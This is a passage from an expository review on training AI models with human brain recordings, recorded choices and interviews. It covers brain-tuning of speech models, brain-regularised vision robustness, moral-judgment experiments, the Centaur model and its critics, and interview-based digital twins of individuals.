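But the decoding rate can also overestimate how useful brain data is for training. In many experiments the decoder recovers something the researchers already had, such as the image they showed. Recovering that image from a brain scan at several bits a second shows that the information reached the brain, but adds nothing to a training set that already includes the image. Decoding rates don't measure what the brain added, which is the useful part for training.

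Written answers have the same weakness to some extent. A language model trained on much of the internet can already predict most of what a typical person will write, so many of the 760 bits per dollar would be redundant. Brain recordings overlap less with its training data, so each bit might add more information, or might only add information about blood flow. The most direct test would be to spend the same amount on each kind of data, train two copies of a model, one on each, and compare them on tasks that neither was trained on.

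## Fine-tuning existing AI models on brain recordings

Collecting people's opinions in writing costs much less than scanning their brains, so the best argument for training AI on scans is that they might show how people reach an answer. AI developers already use process supervision, which trains a language model on the steps of its reasoning as well as on the final answer, and this has improved models' performance in mathematics. Mineault and colleagues propose treating brain recordings as another record of such steps. A person may answer a moral question with a single word, but a scan made while they decide could contain traces of what they considered first.

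Proponents expect fine-tuning on brain recordings to produce models that cope better with out-of-distribution inputs. A network can learn to give the right answers by relying on the wrong features. For example, an image classifier might learn to tell cows from camels by the background, if that was a good clue in its training photographs. It could agree with people about every one of those photographs and still label a cow on sand as a camel. If the network also had to match the activity of a brain looking at the photographs, relying on the background should make that match worse, because animals' visual systems give backgrounds much less weight.

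This works only if the recording captures the relevant part of the process and the model can't easily match the recording through a shortcut. A coarse recording allows more shortcuts than a detailed one.

There are also cheaper alternatives to brain data. Mineault and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people clicked on the important parts of a picture. Networks trained to focus on the same parts relied less on fine, unreliable details and were harder to fool with small changes to the image. They also matched neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, better than before, even though their extra training used only clicks.

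### How brain-tuning works

Researchers first trained language models on brain recordings mainly to predict brain activity better. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) describes fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on brain recordings of people reading. The tuned model predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than the original did. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) named the method brain-tuning and tested whether it also makes speech models better at other tasks.

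They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling podcast. The scanner produced an image about every two seconds. They kept only the points in the hearing and language regions that responded reliably when a person heard the same story again, which left 30,000 to 50,000 points per person.

During training, the speech model processes the same stories in 16-second windows and turns each window into a series of activity vectors. A simple mapping averages these into one vector, *ō*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*, to predict the scan. If *y* is the real scan, training tries to minimize

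‖*Wō* − *y*‖²

which is the sum of the squared errors over all the points. The researchers also adjust the timing to allow for the slow blood response.

The error then changes the speech model as well as the mapping. Suppose a unit in the model has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 in the mapping, so the prediction is 1, but the scan shows 1.4. Training could correct this by raising the weight to 0.7 or the activity to 2.8. A model built only to predict scans could keep its features fixed and change just the weight. Brain-tuning also changes the activity, which might make the speech model better at other tasks.

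Moussa and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each participant. They used 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop, and one for the final test.

### What the speech models gained

They tuned Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and part of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters. They measured brain alignment as the correlation between predicted and real activity, adjusted for noise. On the test story, alignment with the language regions rose by 30 percent for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. It didn't rise significantly for Whisper, or for any of the models in the primary auditory regions.

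The researchers also checked whether the match depended on meaning or only on sound. They removed the part of the models' activity that they could predict from simple features of the audio, such as its frequencies and combinations of speech sounds, and measured alignment again. In the language regions, this reduced alignment less for the brain-tuned versions of all three models than for the originals, so the tuned models' match with those regions depended less on sound.

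Moussa and colleagues then tested the models on six other tasks. Brain-tuning improved performance on all of them except recognizing emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. To find out why, the researchers replaced the scans with other training targets:

| Training target | Result |
|---|---|
| Scans paired with the wrong audio | Generally worse than the original model |
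| No scans, only further training on the stories' audio | About the same as the original |
| The internal activity of a speech model about nine times as large | Equal to or better than the original, but generally behind brain-tuning |
| The internal activity of Llama 2, a text model | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most |

The first two comparisons are good evidence that the gains came from the brain data rather than from extra training. The last one weakens the case for improving AI this way, because Llama 2 provided similar benefits without brain recordings.

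Those two tasks were also odd tests of meaning, because both are about how speech sounds. In one, the model had to identify which of 39 speech sounds occurred in a clip. In the other, it had to tell apart three types of sentence from a pronunciation dataset. Moussa and colleagues argue that both tasks still benefit from a grasp of meaning, since tuning on text models helps with them. A better test was matching a spoken request, such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock", to one of 46 actions. Brain-tuning helped with this task too, while tuning on text models helped only with the other two.

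The benefit shrank as the speech model got larger. A brain-tuned HuBERT came close to an untuned version with more than three times as many parameters, in both brain alignment and task performance. This makes brain data less attractive to a company that can train a larger model.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained one model on brain scans from three people, who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They projected the scans onto a common map of the brain, and the model learned to predict each person's scans in turn, using the same mapping for all three. This worked better than predicting the average of their scans, perhaps because averaging removes useful differences.

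With about a fifth of a new person's data, the shared tuned model predicted that person's brain activity as well as the original model did with all of it. A model tuned on one participant needed about twice as much data as the shared one. With all the data, alignment was up to 50 percent higher than the original model's. The improvement also appeared in 16 people from another dataset who had listened to a different story. The gains on electrode recordings in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* suggest that such models learn about more than blood flow.

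Brain-tuning is therefore an advance in predicting brain activity. Moussa and Toneva also found that tuning on Llama 2 always gave lower brain alignment than tuning on scans. But on the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks, the only others they retested, the brain-tuned model matched the Llama-tuned one with enough data and didn't clearly beat it.

### Removing brain alignment

If resembling the brain helps a language model, making the model less brain-like should make it perform worse. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested this with BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, using fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*.

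Merlin and Toneva attached two outputs to each model, one for predicting words and one for predicting the scan. They trained the second output to predict the scan as accurately as possible, while a reversed error signal changed the rest of the model to make those predictions worse. Continued training on word prediction preserved the model's ability to process the text. A control model went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order. They kept only pairs of models that differed in brain alignment but predicted words about equally well.

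They then compared the pairs on more than 200 datasets that test knowledge of language, for example whether a model's activity distinguishes "the cucumber was hurled" from "the cucumber were hurled". A model won on a dataset if it scored significantly higher than its partner. Overall, the models without brain alignment won less often than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* data (*p* = 0.055), and the results with the other recordings were inconsistent because the procedure had removed little alignment. Averaged over all the models, the controls led in every area, including grammar, meaning and reasoning, but the difference was not significant in any single area. Win rates also don't measure how large the differences in score were.

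Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for competence in language, but their experiment shows only that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information needed for language tasks. A reader's brain activity depends on the meaning and grammar of the text, so removing whatever predicts that activity will probably remove some information about meaning and grammar. Shuffled scans bear no relation to the text, so removing what predicts them would remove little of this information from the control model. To show that resembling the brain matters in itself, researchers would need a control that removes an equal amount of other information about the text.

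Merlin and Toneva also trained models to become more brain-like. These beat the shuffled control in every combination of model and recordings, and the original, untuned model in most. The comparison with the untuned model is the one that matters when deciding whether to use brain data.

### Robustness in vision

Earlier work on images had the more practical aim of making image classifiers harder to fool. Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. People usually don't notice these changes, which suggested that training a network to process images more like a brain might help.

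Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 images and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in their visual cortex. For each pair of images, they calculated how similar the mouse's two responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to classify a different set of images while matching these similarities. For each pair, the penalty was

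α × [arctanh(*S*_network) − arctanh(*S*_mouse)]²

where *S* is the similarity and α sets how much the brain data counts. The function arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, so that the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than the difference between 0 and 0.05.

On the noisiest images, the network was about 50 percent accurate, compared with about 20 percent for one trained only to classify. Matching shuffled similarities, or those from another artificial network, helped less. The mouse data also improved resistance to adversarial examples, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. A mouse presumably knows nothing about most of the categories, so the network can't have learned much about the objects from the data. The data may have helped by making the network rely more on coarse patterns, which noise disturbs less.

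Later projects used macaques. One of them, *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), trained a network to classify images and predict neurons at the same time, and tested it on 14 kinds of image corruption. Mineault and colleagues collected these results:

| Brain data | How the researchers used it | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Matched similarities between images | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
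| 188 macaque inferotemporal neurons | Matched similarities between images | Adversarial examples | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons | Built a first stage that works like V1 | Adversarial examples | 18.1% to 37.1% |
| 458 macaque V1 neurons | Predicted neurons while classifying | Image corruption | 9.0% |

These gains are large, but most of the projects compared their networks with ordinary ones with no defense. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly.

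To compare the two approaches, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. They first gave this teacher adversarial training on simple synthetic data. They then trained students on the teacher's labels, and some students also had to match the similarities between examples in the teacher's three inner layers. The matching used only clean examples. With the smallest training set, the students had these accuracies under attack:

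| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's inner activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher's activity closed about three quarters of the gap between no defense and adversarial training, even though the student had never trained on an adversarial example. This supports the idea that copying a process transfers more than copying its answers. But adding activity matching to adversarial training gained at most 1 percentage point over adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a developer could get the same improvement by doubling the computing power.

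The simulation also favored brain data, because the researchers could read the teacher's activity perfectly. When they repeated it with small photographs and added noise to the activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Li and colleagues had also found that raw recordings from real mice didn't give the large improvement. They got it only by first training a model to predict the neurons' activity and using its noise-free predictions instead, so a sensory digital twin can be a useful intermediate step.

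No later study seems to have compared networks trained on brain data with the strongest defenses, and related findings give less reason to expect the brain-trained networks to do better. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine networks with adversarial training were no more similar to the macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a similar point about how networks sort images into categories. A network can evidently become robust without becoming brain-like, though these findings don't settle whether becoming brain-like would make it robust. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) raises the possibility that the neurons themselves are no harder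 to fool than the best artificial networks, in which case copying them can't provide a better defense.

### Moral decisions

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, made the first attempt to test whether brain data could improve a model's moral judgment. They used fMRI scans from a 2013 study in which people read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each one from 1 to 4. They reduced each scan to 1,024 regions and trained four language models to predict the activity in them.

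They also trained the models on ETHICS, a set of moral questions with answers supplied by people, and used other questions from it as the test. Guessing scores about 50 percent. These are the average scores on the everyday-morality questions:

| Model | ETHICS and scans | ETHICS only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.0% (35 runs) | 58.3% (7 runs) |
| BERT-large | 62.0% (28 runs) | 59.2% (16 runs) |
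| RoBERTa-large | 80.6% (4 runs) | 79.0% (18 runs) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 52.9% (9 runs) | 64.1% (3 runs) |

The scans gave no consistent benefit. Two models did slightly better with them and two did worse. Training on the scans alone didn't help either.

The tuned models were little or no better at predicting brain activity. DeBERTa's correlation with scans it hadn't trained on was 0.271 before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on ETHICS and the scans, while RoBERTa's fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The models also predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which were included as a control. The experiment therefore didn't produce a model with more brain-like moral reasoning, so it can't show whether such a model would make better moral judgments.

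No one seems to have since tried to fine-tune a language model on brain data from moral or social decisions. (Mineault and colleagues treat the brain's reward signals as a separate problem.) The reverse approach has had some success. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) describes fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 on text about social and emotional situations. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting MEG recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*. Ordinary text can apparently make a model somewhat more brain-like in this area, and it costs far less than scanning.

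### How an effect could stay hidden

Karpov and colleagues call for more data on moral reasoning, and Mineault and colleagues also suspect there was too little of it. With few scans, much of what the model learns is noise. The brain's response to whether an act was wrong may also be much smaller than its response to reading a sentence. A weak signal that would show up in a hundred hours of recordings could easily be missed in a small dataset.

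The models' scores were very noisy too. RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from about 50 to 92 percent between training runs. Suppose the scans really improved accuracy by 2 percentage points and the runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is probably an underestimate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need roughly

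16 × 10² / 2² = 400

runs with the scans and another 400 without them. Karpov and colleagues report 4 and 18 for RoBERTa, so they could have found only a very large effect.

A small dataset isn't a complete explanation, though. The *Harry Potter* recordings that Merlin and Toneva used contain only about 40 minutes per person, and they were enough to change how well BERT predicted brain activity. Another explanation may be that fMRI contains nothing useful about moral judgment that a language model can't already learn from text.

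### What a fair test would need

A better experiment would start with long recordings of each person making moral decisions. Before testing the model's judgment, the researchers would check that tuning had improved its predictions of new scans, and that the improvement was larger in regions involved in moral reasoning than in visual regions. If either check failed, there would be no point in asking the moral questions.

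They would also need four comparison models. The first would train on shuffled scans, and the second on the same scenarios without scans. The third would train on the participants' own ratings, which take almost no extra effort to collect once someone is in the scanner. The fourth would train on the internal activity of a stronger language model, because brain-tuning failed to beat that method on speech. Each version would need enough runs to detect a small difference.

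If the model receives scans as input, the researchers should also test it without them. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to turn fMRI recordings into text with a small Llama model. The model learned to bypass the noisy scans and predict text from text. A moral reasoning model could do the same, and its answers might sound thoughtful even if the brain data had no influence on them.

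The starting model also matters. The gains in speech shrank as models got larger, and the largest language model in these tuning experiments had about a billion parameters, so a benefit for BERT would be weak evidence of a benefit for the best current systems. Finally, the test questions should differ from the training scenarios in ways that make shortcuts fail. For example, a model might have learned that stories mentioning knives usually describe something wrong. A good test would include a story about a surgeon who saves a patient with a knife and another about a polite letter that ruins an innocent person.

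## Models trained on the recorded choices of many people

Records of people's choices, like written answers, are much cheaper to collect than brain scans. Researchers can turn the choices into training data by writing out each experiment as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial, and which key they pressed. A language model then learns to predict the key presses.

### From a gamble to a training signal

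In one such experiment, a participant chooses between two lotteries. Lottery N pays 4 points with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise nothing, while lottery U pays 3 points for certain. The participant presses U, although N pays slightly more on average (3.2 points). In the transcript, double angle brackets mark the chosen key, and training scores the model only on predicting that key, not on predicting the wording of the instructions.

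The loss is the usual one for imitation learning, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the key the participant pressed. If the model gave U a probability of 0.7 and N a probability of 0.3, the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, if the participant pressed U, and −log 0.3, or 1.20, if the participant pressed N.

Without more information about a person, a model does best by matching how often people make each choice. If 70 percent of people choose U and the rest choose N, a model that always gives U a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while a more confident model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76.

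The transcript also includes the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has taken the safe lottery nine times in a row will probably take it again, so the model might raise its predicted probability to 0.95, which would reduce the loss to 0.05 if the participant does. Much of the dispute over these models concerns how heavily they rely on such habits.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They transcribed 160 experiments by hand into a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. The tasks include gambles, slot machines, memory tests, and a game in which players take spaceships to other planets to look for treasure. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session.

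The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. They kept its weights fixed and added small trainable tables called adapters. Where a layer of the network would normally multiply its input *X* by a table of weights *W*, it now computes

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

*L*₁ has only 8 columns and *L*₂ only 8 rows, so for a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, the two adapter tables have 128,000 weights between them, while *W* has 64 million. The adapters added 0.15 percent to Llama's parameters. Training took one pass through the data and about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training made the model overfit, meaning it fitted the training data more closely but did worse on new data.

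Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10 percent of participants they had left out of training, and on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular tasks. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
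| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Treasure game with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in six kinds of task it hadn't been trained on, including moral decisions and economic games.

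Some of these comparisons were easy to win. In the three-option task, random guessing has a loss of 1.10, so the cognitive model, which Binz and colleagues had fitted to the two-option version, was barely better than chance. For the new participants, they fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the older models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately. Centaur, by contrast, could pick up each participant's habits from the transcript.

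Fine-tuning also made Centaur's internal activity more like a human brain's. Binz and colleagues used fMRI scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in versions of the treasure game that weren't in the training data. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. The virtual rat similarly came to resemble a rat's brain after learning only from movement. Centaur's advantage was much smaller outside decision tasks. When five people read sentences in a scanner, its correlation with their brain activity was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, a barely significant difference. In the game, Centaur's activity may predict brain activity better mainly because it contains more information about what the person is about to choose.

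### Does Centaur understand the task?

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in participants' earlier choices. Centaur beat those models even when the transcript contained no task, and without the earlier choices it did worse than them on some tasks.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time and ignore everything else. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in both conditions. When they deleted everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

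Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions. The test with the letter J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The transcript still showed a participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor should have concluded that this person was ignoring the order. The list of bare key presses is more telling, because it shows that habit alone can be enough to beat an established theory of the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it must use some of the information about the task. Liu and Ding accept this, and say their results don't invalidate the general approach. Centaur's creators had not responded to questions about the study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

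Changing a scenario's wording can test whether a model understands it or is only familiar with similar text, without relying on earlier choices. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. For example, in a scenario about someone cutting off an elder's beard, "to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average rating for the beard scenario was −2.9 with the old wording and 0.5 with the new.

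Centaur's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios, but only 0.61 on the new ones. People's ratings of a scenario changed by 2.2 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25. Llama's results were almost the same as Centaur's, with a correlation of 0.64 and an average change of 1.18, so training on ten million human choices had not brought Centaur's moral judgments closer to people's here. Some of the new scenarios were absurd (in one, an elderly mosquito misses an elevator), so this was a harder test than most practical uses. Still, near-perfect agreement on well-known scenarios was clearly poor evidence that Centaur judged them for the same reasons as people.

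### Centaur as a simulated participant

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and then receives the person's actual choice. To replace a participant in an experiment, it has to continue from its own choices. Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that repeats the last choice. If one slot machine pays off more often for 50 trials and then the other does, this model will predict most of a person's choices correctly, since people usually stick with a machine for a while. But when it plays by itself, it may stay with the first machine long after the other has started paying off more often.

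Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In some runs it never switched machines, and Llama behaved more naturally even though it was worse at predicting individual choices. For this task, the researchers compared both models with choices generated by a standard learning formula, not by people. They used human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which hadn't been trained on this test, stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A specialized cognitive model was better at predicting and simulating people's choices.

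Another test gave conflicting results. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur the way it affects people, and that Centaur didn't shift from exploring to choosing the better slot machine as people do. The teams measured different things, and a model can match people's scores without making choices the way they do.

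Centaur can also exceed human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, as O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. They could also get it to "respond" in one millisecond. Centaur can recall so many digits because a language model has access to everything in its input, so nothing forces it to forget. Psych-101 includes a digit-memory experiment, and Centaur could learn from it how often people fail at ordinary list lengths. That would let it imitate forgetting within the range of the data without having the limited memory that causes forgetting in people.

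### Prediction and explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add the more basic objection that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, psychologists would have learned little, because they want to explain behavior. Bowers compares Centaur and a person to a digital and an analog clock, which show the same time but work in completely different ways.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behavior without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could probably learn any sufficiently regular data, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's creators assume functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does and not by how it is built. Without an argument for that view, the similarity between Centaur's outputs and people's choices can't show that Centaur thinks like a person.

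Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories. The original paper gives an example from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule predicted the choices much less accurately than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better).

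The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that averaged the two considerations scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and is easy to understand. Centaur helped the researchers find this formula but doesn't itself explain the choices.

Fine-tuning may not be needed. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a system called GeCCo uses a language model, without fine-tuning it, to write cognitive models as short computer programs. The programs matched or beat Centaur and remained readable.

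### Newer data and models

Centaur's creators and many collaborators have since built a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ordinary language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant. Post-training nearly always made the models worse at predicting human choices. The effect was small but grew with each generation of Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that developers reward assistants for correct answers, even on questions that people often get wrong.

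The paper also partly answers Centaur's critics. On Psych-201 tasks that weren't in its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is good evidence that it learned something that carries over to new experiments, but it doesn't show whether Centaur learned to understand the tasks or became better at modeling how people's choices follow one another.

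Be.FM adds behavioral science literature to the training data, and HumanLLM adds social media posts. *HumanDec* (2026) extends the approach to images. Models trained on the correct labels generally predicted people's answers better overall, but when someone misidentified an image, models trained on human choices more often predicted the exact mistake.

### Social-science experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to questions closer to people's opinions. Its dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, all with nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several messages and answer a question, such as how worried they are about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7. The model receives the message,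 the question, and the person's age, race, gender, income and similar details, and learns to predict the answer.

The researchers trained their models, called Socrates, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They mainly measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution. This distance runs from 0 to 1, so 0.15 is about 0.9 points on a seven-point question.

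| Model | Distance from people's answers (lower is better) | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Estimated best possible | 0.125 | Not estimated |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen matched the distribution of people's answers no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning reduced the distance between the predicted and real distributions by 26 percent, to 13 percent below that of GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model. Gains were larger when the model had trained on part of the same experiment. With a smaller Llama model, the distance for unseen messages fell by 71 percent, and the predictions were about as close to the real answers as a second sample of people would be. This could be very useful to a researcher deciding which of 25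 messages to test first.

But predictions for individuals got worse. This can happen even when a model improves, because giving more varied answers can increase its average error. Suppose a third of people answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A model that always says 4 is off by 0.67 points on average. One that gives all three answers at random in the right proportions matches the group perfectly but is off by 0.89. Kolluri and colleagues also tried training the model to prefer a person's real answer to one from someone with a different background. This raised individual accuracy to 74.0 percent, only about 1 point above the original model, and matched the distribution less well.

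### Where individuals come in

Age, income and other background details are evidently little help in predicting how a particular person will answer. Binz and colleagues found the same with Psych-201. They gave language models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, as a short interview. Predictions changed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. These models hadn't been trained to use such details, so fine-tuning might help, but the gain in Kolluri and colleagues' experiment was small.

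Centaur reproduces some of the variety among people. In the treasure game, some participants plan ahead and others mostly repeat what worked last time, and Centaur's simulated runs included both types and mixtures of the two. However, a run that resembles a planner's isn't a copy of any particular planner in the data. The transcripts in Psych-101 generally don't include personality or background, so the model's only information about a participant is their earlier choices in that session, which Xie and Zhu criticized it for relying on.

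A short history of choices gives the model limited information about a person. Twenty choices between slot machines may show that someone is cautious, or just that they like the machine on the left. The model keeps nothing specific to that person after the session, so it starts the next experiment with no information about them. Without a history of someone's choices, it can predict only what people typically do in a task, and most of its tasks are laboratory games played by participants from rich Western countries. Some researchers have used Centaur as the base for twins of individuals, but they have to supply the information about each person themselves.

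## How a language-model twin of one person is built

To build a language-model twin of a person, the maker collects material about them, condenses or organizes it, and gives it to a language model. The maker then asks the model new questions as if it were that person.

The material for a twin can be an interview, a questionnaire, or existing text such as messages, diaries and published work. In an interview, people can bring up whatever they think matters, and one sentence about working part-time since a back injury gives information about a person's health, job and prospects. A questionnaire is easier to score and has the same questions for everyone, but it misses anything its designers didn't think of. Existing text requires no new work from the person, though they may never have written about the subject the twin is asked about.

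### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, made twins of 1,052 Americans chosen to roughly match the adult population. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life story and their views on current issues and made up follow-up questions. The researchers took the script from an existing project, so they couldn't tailor it to their tests. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants received $60 for the interview and a first round of tests. At $1,000 an hour, the same amount would pay for less than four minutes of fMRI scanning.

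The tests included the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and lives, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. Participants also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated all the tests two weeks later, which let the researchers measure each person's test-retest accuracy, or how often the person gave the same answer both times.

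To make a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into the model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate the person. For other twins, the prompt contained the person's survey answers, either alone or with the transcript, but never the answers the twin had to predict. For comparison, the researchers built one set of twins from only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and another from a paragraph the person had written about themselves.

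The main score was normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's test-retest accuracy

The interview twins, using GPT-4o, gave the same GSS answer as the person they modeled 65.67 percent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.53 percent of the time, so the normalized accuracy was 0.83.

Different publications cite different figures for this study because the researchers have revised it. The first version gave 0.85 for interviews. A later one, which leaves out 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, gave 0.83. In November 2026 the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, and accuracy rose again. The last column divides the new accuracies by the participants' 79.5 percent:

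| What the model received | Normalized accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 | Normalized accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph by the person | 0.71 | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographics only | 0.74 | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Interviews and surveys were equally useful overall, but interviews helped more with questions about work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers helped more with attitudes. Personality scores from twins built on both sources had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' own scores, compared with 0.73 for twins built on demographics alone and 0.95 for the participants' retest scores. In the five experiments, the twins mostly got the order of the effects right but made them about five times too large.

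The extra information didn't help with the economic games. In one game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview twins missed people's choices by 0.28 on average. The demographics-only twins missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would miss by 0.28. The participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues found that the model's choices were too close to whatever would earn the most money, and that giving it more information about the person didn't correct this. They also suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

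Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behavior, but they designed the study and collected the data before that. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026.

### Normalized accuracy, worked through

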